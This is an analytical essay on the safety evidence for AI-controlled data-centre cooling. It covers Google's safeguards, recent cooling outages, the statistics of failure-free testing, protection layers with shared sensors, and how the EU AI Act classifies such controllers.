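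A data hall can tolerate failed control experiments, as a tokamak can, only before customers' servers arrive. Engineers commonly test a new hall's cooling with electric heaters in place of the servers. A policy could control the plant during those tests while staff stopped fans and pumps, gave the policy false sensor readings or suddenly raised the heat load. If the room became too hot, staff could switch off the heaters, a safe state that is no longer available once the hall opens. The heaters would not reproduce how servers speed up their own fans in warm air, and the new chillers would be cleaner than after five years' use, but the test would still show how the policy and its fallback controller handle a real pump failure.

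## Operators' reports and the record of cooling failures

Trials end after days or months, but operators that keep using a learned controller gain years of experience with it. Google probably has the most such experience in data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a short post on the website of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes how Google moved from using AI for advice to letting it control cooling automatically, and lists eight safeguards.

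### From advice to automatic control

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied themselves. The operators told the developers that the system had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Approving new settings every five minutes, for example, would mean 288 approvals a day. The operators wanted the same savings without the manual work.

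The automatic version was running in several Google data centres by August 2018. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sends it to the plant, where a local system checks it again and carries it out.

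After automation, operators no longer vetted each command before it took effect, which removed a safeguard. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people who already find the checking laborious will probably do it less carefully by the hundredth recommendation, while software applies the same limits every time. But software can check only the limits that someone has written down, and an experienced operator might reject a command for a reason nobody had listed.

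Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving, compared with the plants' performance before AI control, rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The saving is in electricity used per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. A plant that used 0.60 kW per ton, for instance, would use about 0.42 kW per ton after a 30% improvement. The data centre's total electricity bill would fall by much less, since most of the power goes to the computers.

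Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in Google's savings from 12 to 30% to more data. Their graph shows the number of training examples growing from about 12 million to over 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. That period also included a winter, and they do not mention correcting for weather. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather than in hot, so some of the rise could be seasonal.

Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range would include settings that the earlier safety record did not cover, so the experience of 2018 is only partial evidence of how safe a controller with more freedom would be.

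Two of the practices that Gamble and Gao mention probably made the plants safer. Spreading the load across more machines keeps spare capacity running, which helps if one machine stops. In winter the automatic system produced colder water than usual, which gives a room more time before it overheats. But the company chose these examples for a public announcement and published none that made operators uneasy.

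### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list the safeguards in the table. The last column adds what each one depends on.

| Safeguard | What it does | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the software has low confidence | Confidence has to be low when predictions are wrong |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen action against operators' limits in the cloud, then against local limits on site | Complete limits and accurate readings |
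| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | A safe local response if the link fails |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations while the AI is in control | Accurate sensors |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation | A neutral state that suits the present weather and load |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during failover | Enough time for a gradual change |
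| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI is off | A working local controller and enough available machines |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time | Someone who notices the problem and knows what to do |

Together they resemble the Simplex arrangement, but Google has not published a proof that its fallback can recover the plant from every state the AI may leave it in.

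Some of the eight safeguards protect the plant only if others also work. Uncertainty estimation and verification are meant to stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment. If one gets through, monitoring has to detect the violation, failover has to take control away from the AI, and the backup rules have to bring the plant back within its limits. Recovery fails if any of these three steps fails. If each worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work about 97% of the time.

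Sharing sensors makes both automatic safety checks and human override less reliable. To use invented numbers, suppose three checks each miss one dangerous command in ten. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous command in a thousand gets past all three. But if 20 in a thousand result from a faulty thermometer that all three checks use, at least those 20 get through. The operators' screens may show the same false reading, and then the human override offers no protection either.

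Operators generally trust their data. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that on average more than 90% of respondents were very or mostly confident in qualities such as the accuracy and timeliness of their operational data. That confidence needs checking. In BCOOLER's plant, for example, two of the temperature sensors disagreed by 2°F in normal operation.

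Because Google's AI runs in the cloud, its link to the plant can also fail. The local system then needs a limit on how long it keeps the last settings before handing control to the backup rules. Keeping them for a few minutes is usually harmless, but settings chosen on a cool morning may provide too little cooling by noon. Gamble and Gao do not give the time limit or define the neutral state. The neutral state presumably means cautious settings with plenty of cooling, since a cooling plant cannot simply switch everything off.

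Smooth transfer, like the smoothed commands in the Chinese trial, delays the response to an emergency. Suppose a controller takes ten minutes to restore missing cooling at a steady rate. The illustrative room would warm by about 0.75 K in that time if cooling had been 5% short, but by 15 K if it had stopped completely. An operator therefore also needs a faster transfer for emergencies, and needs to test both transfers.

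### The dispute over whether Google uses RL

Luo and colleagues say the RL algorithm behind BCOOLER is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat counts BCOOLER as field evidence for RL but will not count Google's system without a public primary source showing that it uses RL rather than predictive control. Predictive control uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and chooses the action with the best forecast result.

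Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning", and their description fits either reinforcement learning or predictive control. BCOOLER also predicts the results of many candidate actions and picks one, so a brief description of it could sound like predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, were in a good position to know how similar the systems were. But a similar algorithm may not be the same one, and Rawat's stricter standard makes sense for a survey that counts confirmed deployments.

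The label "reinforcement learning" matters for safety mainly because of exploration. BCOOLER explored throughout its trial, but Gamble and Gao do not mention exploration in describing Google's controller, which removes low-confidence actions. If Google's controller never explores, its years of operation are good evidence about learned predictions and fallback controllers, but no evidence that exploration is safe in a working data centre.

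### What companies have disclosed since

The more detailed paper by Luo and colleagues covers two commercial plants, not Google's data centres. Commercial suppliers have since given precise figures for savings but have mostly described safety in general terms, although Phaidra published its measurements of temperature overshoot.

The number of switch-offs would be more informative than another energy figure. Gamble and Gao do not report it, and it is missing from the accounts of BCOOLER and of Yokkaichi after the 35-day trial. Frequent switch-offs without an outage would suggest the safeguards worked but the policy needed improvement. No switch-offs could mean that the policy was excellent or the monitor was too insensitive, and an engineer could tell which from the temperature records.

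Donnellan and colleagues write that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those with experience are reluctant to share results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. The lack of public case studies slows adoption by others.

Most operators are still unwilling to give AI this kind of authority. In the survey, 31% would let a properly trained system set values such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, while 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. The share of operators that actually use learned control could be far smaller than the 31% that would allow it.

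### A three-millisecond voltage drop

Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed report on a cooling failure at a Dutch data centre run by another company. The report shows how a brief fault can disable the equipment that a fallback controller depends on, though it does not mention learned control.

At 1:24 a.m. local time on 16 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop reached both of the site's power feeds, and protective breakers cut them off. One backup power system took over and another failed. The chiller controller went offline and did not signal the chilled-water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing. A redundant cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. Staff had to switch the pumps from automatic to manual to restore the flow.

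| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Remote monitoring of the storage equipment raises a high-temperature alarm |
| 41 minutes | Alerts show network switches above 60°C |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | All six storage clusters have shut down because of heat |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | Google's monitoring alerts engineers to rising temperatures in the hall |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44°C |
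| 3 hours 31 minutes | All the servers and network devices that engineers can reach for one of the services are off |
| 4 hours 41 minutes | Cooling is fully restored |

Customers experienced disruption for 14 hours and 55 minutes in total, because restarting the services took much longer than restoring the cooling.

The hall warmed far more slowly than the illustrative room would after a complete stop. That left time to restart the pumps by hand, but staff first had to identify the pumps as the problem during a power failure. Google says its engineers learned about the hall from an alert that came 72 minutes after the first temperature alarm. Google Cloud does not explain the gap. Its planned improvements include earlier alert thresholds for cooling problems, faster automatic shutdown of servers, better staff availability during major events, and a monthly emergency drill for the storage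 service.

A learned controller with Google's eight safeguards could have met the same problem, because failover and backup rules cannot work if the local chiller controller that has to carry them out is offline. The site's interim fix was a portable battery supply for the chiller controllers. Before relying on a fallback controller, operators could briefly cut its power in a planned test and check that the pumps restart without help.

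People eventually restored the water flow by operating the equipment manually, which they have fewer chances to practise when control is automatic. If a plant leaves AI control for one hour every three months, its staff see the old rules in action for only four hours a year. Some may never have run the plant without AI. Experienced replacements may also be hard to hire, since more than half of respondents in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues have difficulty finding qualified candidates.

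*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) observes that operators of automated data centres increasingly oversee changing systems in which errors can spread faster. Regular practice at moving pumps and valves by hand would help. A working data centre could return to its old controller for one day a month, giving up only about 3% of its energy savings, and staff could practise during part of that day.

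### Other cooling failures in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, cold weather contributed to a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, that stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, a large exchange operator, for more than ten hours. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system overloaded and temperatures rose. In a statement reported by Dey for Reuters, CyrusOne said it had since installed more backup cooling. A learned controller that takes advantage of cold weather, as Google's does, would still depend on people doing such seasonal tasks correctly.

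Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US physics laboratory, trace the start of a cooling failure to a blown inverter in one uninterruptible power supply. An inverter converts direct current to alternating current. All the chillers and water pumps shut down, and staff switched off computers to reduce the heat. When the laboratory presented the slides, it had not yet established why the inverter failed, why the supply did not switch to the generators, or why every chiller and pump stopped.

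Several hospital failures in June 2026 happened during hot weather. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident at Queen Alexandra Hospital on 24 June, after several chillers failed during a heat wave. Operating theatres, heart-treatment laboratories, scanners and digital systems became too warm, and the hospital postponed some planned care. The trust linked the disruption to both the heat and the chiller failures but did not say why the chillers had failed.

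The chillers were running again by the next day, but Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust reported that vital infrastructure was taking much longer than normal to cool because of the weather. The trust ended the incident on 27 June, saying that engineers had restored full cooling capacity and temperatures were stabilising.

The heat balance from the first section explains why recovery can be so slow. To cool a room by $\Delta T$, a plant needs about

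$$t=\frac{C\,\Delta T}{Q-P} ,$$

where $C$, $Q$ and $P$ are again the room's heat capacity, the heat removed and the heat produced. If the plant can remove 1.1 MW from the illustrative 1 MW room, cooling it by 10 K takes 33 minutes. If hot weather reduces the plant's capacity to 1.02 MW, it takes about 2 hours 45 minutes. Walls and equipment that have been hot for hours hold more heat and take longer still. A controller that has used up the spare capacity therefore makes a failure harder to recover from, even if it did nothing to cause the failure.

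The same heat wave disrupted other hospitals. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals declare critical incidents as heat causes IT failures* (2026) reported that cooling failures left the Norfolk and Norwich hospitals trust without any working MRI scanners, and that the trust cancelled at least 254 outpatient appointments. Dutch IT Channel's *Belgische ziekenhuizen stellen operaties uit door hitte in EPD-datacenter* reported that two Belgian hospitals postponed some operations because of heat-related problems in their patient-record supplier's data centre.

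### How often outages happen

Outages of all kinds are becoming less common at individual organisations. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 47% of operators had experienced an outage with some impact in the previous three years, compared with 74% in 2020. If outages occurred at random and at a steady rate, 47% would mean about one outage every five years per organisation. One in ten of the operators that had an outage described their worst one as serious or severe.

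Power failures were the main cause of 56% of the most recent outages in the survey, more than any other cause, although only 85 people answered that question. A power fault can also stop the cooling, as the Dutch case shows, so assigning each outage to one cause understates how often cooling is involved.

The outage analysis by Donnellan and colleagues uses a separate survey in which 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to significant outages. The most common error was failing to follow procedures, which CyrusOne also blamed for the failure at Aurora. Automation could prevent some of these mistakes, but only 40% of operators now expect AI to reduce the risk of human error, down 11 percentage points from a year earlier.

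The total number of incidents can rise even while the risk at each site falls, because companies keep building data centres. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports this kind of total, based on a register of energy incidents. The rate per site is more useful for judging a controller, preferably with separate figures for sites with and without learned control.

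### Why learned control does not appear among the stated causes

None of the causes that operators gave for these cooling failures involves a learned controller. The small number of deployments could explain this without any help from good safeguards. Suppose the press reports 12 cooling outages a year and learned controllers run 1% of data centres. If those controllers were as safe as conventional ones, they would be involved in 0.12 reported outages a year, or about one every eight years. If they made outages three times as likely, the figure would be about 0.36, and there would still be a 70% chance of a year without one. (The 12 outages and the 1% are invented.)

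Effective safeguards would also keep learned controllers out of the news, because a violation that the fallback controller corrects within ten minutes causes no outage and the operator has no reason to announce it. Safeguards probably explain part of the good record at Google and Yokkaichi, but without counts of switch-offs and overrides, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards prevented many failures or were rarely needed.

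Public records miss larger incidents too. Donnellan and colleagues found 122 publicly reported outages in 2025 but rate the accuracy of public reports as poor, because they cover mainly big interruptions and often lack detail. Uptime Institute's most accurate data come from incident reports that operators share under non-disclosure agreements. Even the surveys could miss a control problem, because their list of main causes includes cooling but has no separate entry for the software that controls it. An operator whose learned controller let a room overheat might choose "cooling".

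An investigation can also stop before it reaches the control software. In October 2026, Google Cloud had an outage in London that involved power, not cooling. Its updates on the first day, in *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), mentioned only a "power event". According to *Google Cloud* (2026), an article on the German technology site speicherguide.de, the company later reported that control logic had misinterpreted a voltage signal, so the backup generators did not start. The article does not describe that logic as learned. If the investigation had ended on the first day, the public record would have listed an ordinary power failure.

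A learned controller's contribution would be even harder to find if it made a failure worse without starting it. Suppose a pump breaks in a room that the controller has allowed to warm from 22 to 27°C, with a spare chiller switched off to save energy. An investigator would correctly name the broken pump as the cause. To learn whether the controller had shortened the time available to respond, the investigator would need a record of who or what was in control, the temperature, and which machines were ready to take over when the pump failed.

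## How much evidence would be enough

The trials and the operators' reports offer much the same reassurance, a number of hours in which nothing went wrong. An operator can use that number to calculate an upper limit on how often something will go wrong later, but the limit is higher than most people would guess.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose violations occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ an hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is

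$$P(\text{none in } T\text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T} .$$

By the usual convention, a clean run rules out any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda T}$ to 0.05 gives the upper limit

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T} .$$

Zhan and colleagues report 2,000 hours without a violation, which puts the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.0015 an hour, or about 13 a year. Their policy may well be much better than that, but a policy that averaged one violation every four weeks would still have had about one chance in twenty of producing the same record. For the 79 hours in which the policy ran every cooling unit in one room or the other, the upper limit is almost one violation a day.

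A room hot enough to shut down its servers would also have counted as a violation, so the trial gives the same upper bound for shutdowns, about 13 a year. The data centre's operators would expect fewer because of the spare units, the alarms and the physics of the room. The hours without a violation add little to their confidence.

One violation during a test raises the limit from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$. A team that planned to run for 3,000 hours without a violation would then need about 4,700 hours in total, with no second violation, to support the same claim.

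### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant rate, independent hours, test conditions similar to those in later operation, and an unchanged policy. None of these assumptions fits cooling plants well.

Violations tend to come in bouts, because a hot afternoon or a fan failure lasts for hours. The formula then bounds the number of bouts. If each bout lasted ten hours, 13 bouts a year would mean 130 hours outside the limit.

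Weather is a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose a policy is safe except in the hottest 100 hours of the year, when it breaks a limit once every ten hours on average. It will cause ten violations a year, and a 2,000-hour trial in spring will find none of them. A year-long trial includes only 100 hot hours, so even if it found no violations, the upper bound on the hot-weather violation rate would be 3% an hour. Lowering that bound to one violation in 1,000 hot hours would take 30 summers without a violation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the general point that a changing failure rate needs more testing than a constant one, because testers have to estimate it separately for each set of conditions.

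Retraining changes the system being tested. Luo and colleagues trained new networks for BCOOLER every day, so each set was in control for at most 24 hours. A single day without violations supports only an upper limit of one violation every eight hours, which is useless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the same difficulty with repaired programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure.

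An operator can instead test the retraining procedure, treating each day's networks as one sample of its output. Suppose 45 daily versions in a row ran without a violation, which is a cleaner record than BCOOLER's. By the formula, about one version in 15 could still be bad, or 24 bad days a year. Retraining less often helps only a little. If a policy stays fixed for three months and never breaks a limit, its record covers about 2,200 hours, which is still consistent with up to 12 violations a year.

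### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns of the table come from applying the $3/T$ formula to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Dangerous failures an hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years in one plant |
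|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Even the lowest level would require 34 years on one unchanged policy. Most of the plant's chillers would wear out first.

The standard mainly addresses harm to people and the environment, and an overheated server room rarely injures anyone. But $10^{-5}$ failures an hour is not an especially strict target for avoiding outages, since it allows one failure about every 11 years. The survey figures in the previous section imply very roughly one outage of any kind every five years per organisation, so a controller that only just met the target could increase the number of outages by almost half.

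To establish a SIL, designers normally calculate hardware failure rates from component data rather than run equipment for decades. For software, they follow development and checking methods that become stricter at each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another part recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

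### The argument of 1993

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued against relying on tests, using the example of an aircraft computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one computer under test, or 114 years with 10,000.

They then examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six faults had cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to less than 0.1%. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

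The alternative is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people make similar mistakes, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

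Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For someone with no other knowledge, their formula is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{T}{T+t} .$$

After 2,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 2,000 is 50%, and the chance of a year without a failure is only 19%. In data on large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, so few tests would find them.

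### Does the argument apply to cooling?

A cooling controller doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft, and it makes decisions slowly. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can measure very high reliability in a slow system if engineers can test it much faster than real time. A policy that acts every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. A computer that took a tenth of a second per decision could work through all of them in about four days.

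The policy's commands affect the readings it receives next, so the test needs a simulated plant. Four days of computing would show that the policy fails less than once in 100,000 simulated hours. Applying that figure to the real plant still requires evidence about how the simulator differs from it.

Temperature readings from a cooling trial are also more informative than a count of failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can often test a mechanical part under more stress than it will meet in service, whereas programs tend to fail on particular combinations of events that no stress test reveals. A cooling plant can fail in both ways. Heat load and outdoor temperature are recognisable stresses, and temperatures usually approach a limit before they cross it. If the warmest cold-aisle reading in 2,000 hours was 23°C against a limit of 25°C, the trial is better evidence of safety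 than one that reached 24.9°C, although both had zero violations. Published trials would be more useful if they reported the whole distribution of readings. But even readings well below the limit are little evidence that the plant would withstand sudden changes, such as a pump failure or a policy that stops a chiller at the wrong moment.

### Sharing the burden with a protection layer

The strongest reply to the 1993 argument is that the learned controller does not have to meet the whole target by itself. Suppose a separate protection layer watches the room and starts spare cooling when the air gets too warm. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake $\lambda_c$ times an hour, and the layer fails to correct a fraction $p$ of those mistakes, overheating occurs at the rate

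$$\lambda_{\text{overheating}} = \lambda_c\,p .$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100, a controller that fails once in 1,000 hours meets the target of $10^{-5}$ an hour. Demonstrating the controller's failure rate takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days, compared with 34 years to demonstrate the target rate directly.

Similarly, under IEC 61508, designers may not claim fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system unless they build it as a safety system, so any further reduction in risk has to come from other equipment.

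The layer also has to be tested, and showing that it fails less than once in 100 demands takes about 300 demands without a failure. A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours would take 300,000 hours, again 34 years, to produce that many. The saving in time therefore depends on creating demands deliberately. Engineers can warm the layer's sensor, add heat to an empty room or command too little cooling during a supervised test, and check each time that the spare cooling starts. At one test a day, 300 tests take ten months, though ten identical installations could share them and finish in one month.

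Even then, the operator has shown two separate limits with 95% confidence each, and the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. (IEC 61508 would also rate this particular layer by its failures per hour, because the controller might need it about nine times a year. The standard reserves per-demand targets for protection needed no more than once a year.)

### How shared sensors undo the calculation

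Multiplying $\lambda_c$ by $p$ is valid only if the layer works as well during the controller's mistakes as it does in tests. If the controller and the layer share a faulty thermometer, both can fail at once, like the three checks in the previous section. Let $q$ be the fraction of the controller's dangerous mistakes that come from a cause which also disables the layer. The rate becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{overheating}} = \lambda_c\left[q + (1-q)\,p\right] .$$

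With $q$ at only 5%, the room overheats at a rate of about $6\times10^{-5}$ an hour, or once every two years instead of every 11. Making the layer's electronics more reliable barely helps, because the shared thermometer now accounts for most of the risk.

Testing cannot easily show that $q$ is small. For the original calculation to roughly hold, shared failures would have to occur less than once in a million hours, which would take three million failure-free hours to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli give a similar example in which three versions of a program vote. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

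Confidence in the layer has to come mostly from its design. It needs its own sensors, its own power supply and a way to start cooling that bypasses the building management system. Using different designs also helps, although Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is no agreement on how much using different versions of a program improves reliability.

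Even with separate sensors, the layer's failures can still be linked to the controller's. Littlewood and Strigini note that even versions with nothing in common tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. For a cooling plant, the hard input is a heat wave. Suppose very hot weather makes up 5% of the year but accounts for half of the controller's mistakes. The layer fails in one demand in ten on those days, when few spare chillers are available, and in one in 200 otherwise. In tests on randomly chosen days, it would fail in about one demand in 100, but it would fail in about one in 19 of the demands the controller actually made. Some of the 300 tests therefore must be run in hot weather or with the spare chillers switched off.

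### Evidence from other sites and earlier knowledge

A supplier with 34 similar data centres can collect 300,000 hours of operation in one year. Adding hours across sites is legitimate if the sites share one failure rate. But some installations may have a serious flaw, such as a wrongly connected sensor, and the next customer needs to know whether theirs is one of them. The sample for estimating how common such flaws are is only 34 sites, and a clean record at all of them would be compatible with up to 8% of installations being flawed.

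Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, or of how far a difference between them should lower confidence. Learned controllers make this harder because policies trained on each plant's own data differ from site to site, even when the supplier uses the same algorithm. The pooled hours are then stronger evidence about the supplier's method than about any one policy. If every site runs the same policy, pooling is sounder, but one bad update can reach all 34 plants on the same day.

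Pooling also requires operators to share their failures. Otherwise the supplier may count only the sites that went well.

Earlier knowledge can enter the calculation as well. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's method, it counts as $b$ extra hours of clean running:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{b+T}{b+T+t} .$$

Suppose an operator judges that simulator tests and the supplier's record are equivalent to 10,000 clean hours of operation. The chance of a clean year is then 53% before any trial and 58% after 2,000 clean hours. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, it would be 19% after the same trial. The trial added only five percentage points to the operator's figure, and the rest depends on the operator's judgement of the earlier evidence. That judgement deserves more scrutiny than the trial. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme case in which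 an observer who wants to claim a typical life of a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed it at the start.

### What standards and official guidance require

Official guidance relies mainly on separating the learned controller from the protection layer. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, applies functional safety to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI tools used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A cooling plant with a separate protection layer falls into the last category. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which is meant to add them.

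In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, including chillers and pumps. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. The advice is sensible for a cooling plant, but it does not include a failure rate or a number of test hours.

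### Is a cooling controller a safety component?

The EU AI Act places detailed duties on high-risk AI, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The original date was 2 August 2026.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, lists three conditions a controller must meet to fall under this rule. It must be a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be officially designated a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another.

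The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

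A supplier can reasonably argue that a controller which chooses setpoints to save energy is an optimiser. The examples published with the European Commission's draft guidelines tend to support this argument. The Commission classes a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not software that optimises a network. None of its examples for digital infrastructure mentions cooling. The closest comparison may be software that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid, which the Commission does not class as high-risk because separate systems handle the core safety functions.

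But a cooling controller also commands equipment, and some of the traffic examples suggest that it is high-risk for that reason. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, whereas software that only analyses traffic is not. A key advantage of one traffic-control system is better traffic flow, but the Commission emphasises that its failure could cause accidents and block ambulances.

The wording on property adds to the uncertainty. The new definition refers to danger to "persons or property", which could include overheated servers, but the exception for optimisers mentions only "health and safety". If a hospital's records system overheated, the harm to patients would be serious but indirect, and the Commission's draft excludes a grid-forecasting system because it has no direct link to potential harm. The Commission released the draft in May 2026, two months before the European Union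 adopted the new definition, so its examples may not settle the matter.

A controller that only adjusts setpoints, with a working protection layer behind it, is probably not a safety component. It is more likely to count as one if the operator depends on it to prevent overheating, for example after raising the coolant temperature because the learned controller overshoots less. A learned monitor meant to prevent dangerous overheating would be more likely to qualify than the policy it monitors. The supplier's legal argument therefore depends on the protection layer being independent of the controller, much as the calculation with that layer does. If the controller and the protection layer share a thermometer, both the argument and the calculation are weaker.

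According to McCann FitzGerald, controllers already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Daily retraining might not count as such a change. For high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act does not treat changes as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment. The law could therefore treat a retrained policy as the same system even though its statistical record restarts each day.

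The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't set a required number of hours of testing. A provider of a cooling controller would still have to choose the acceptable failure rate and justify it.
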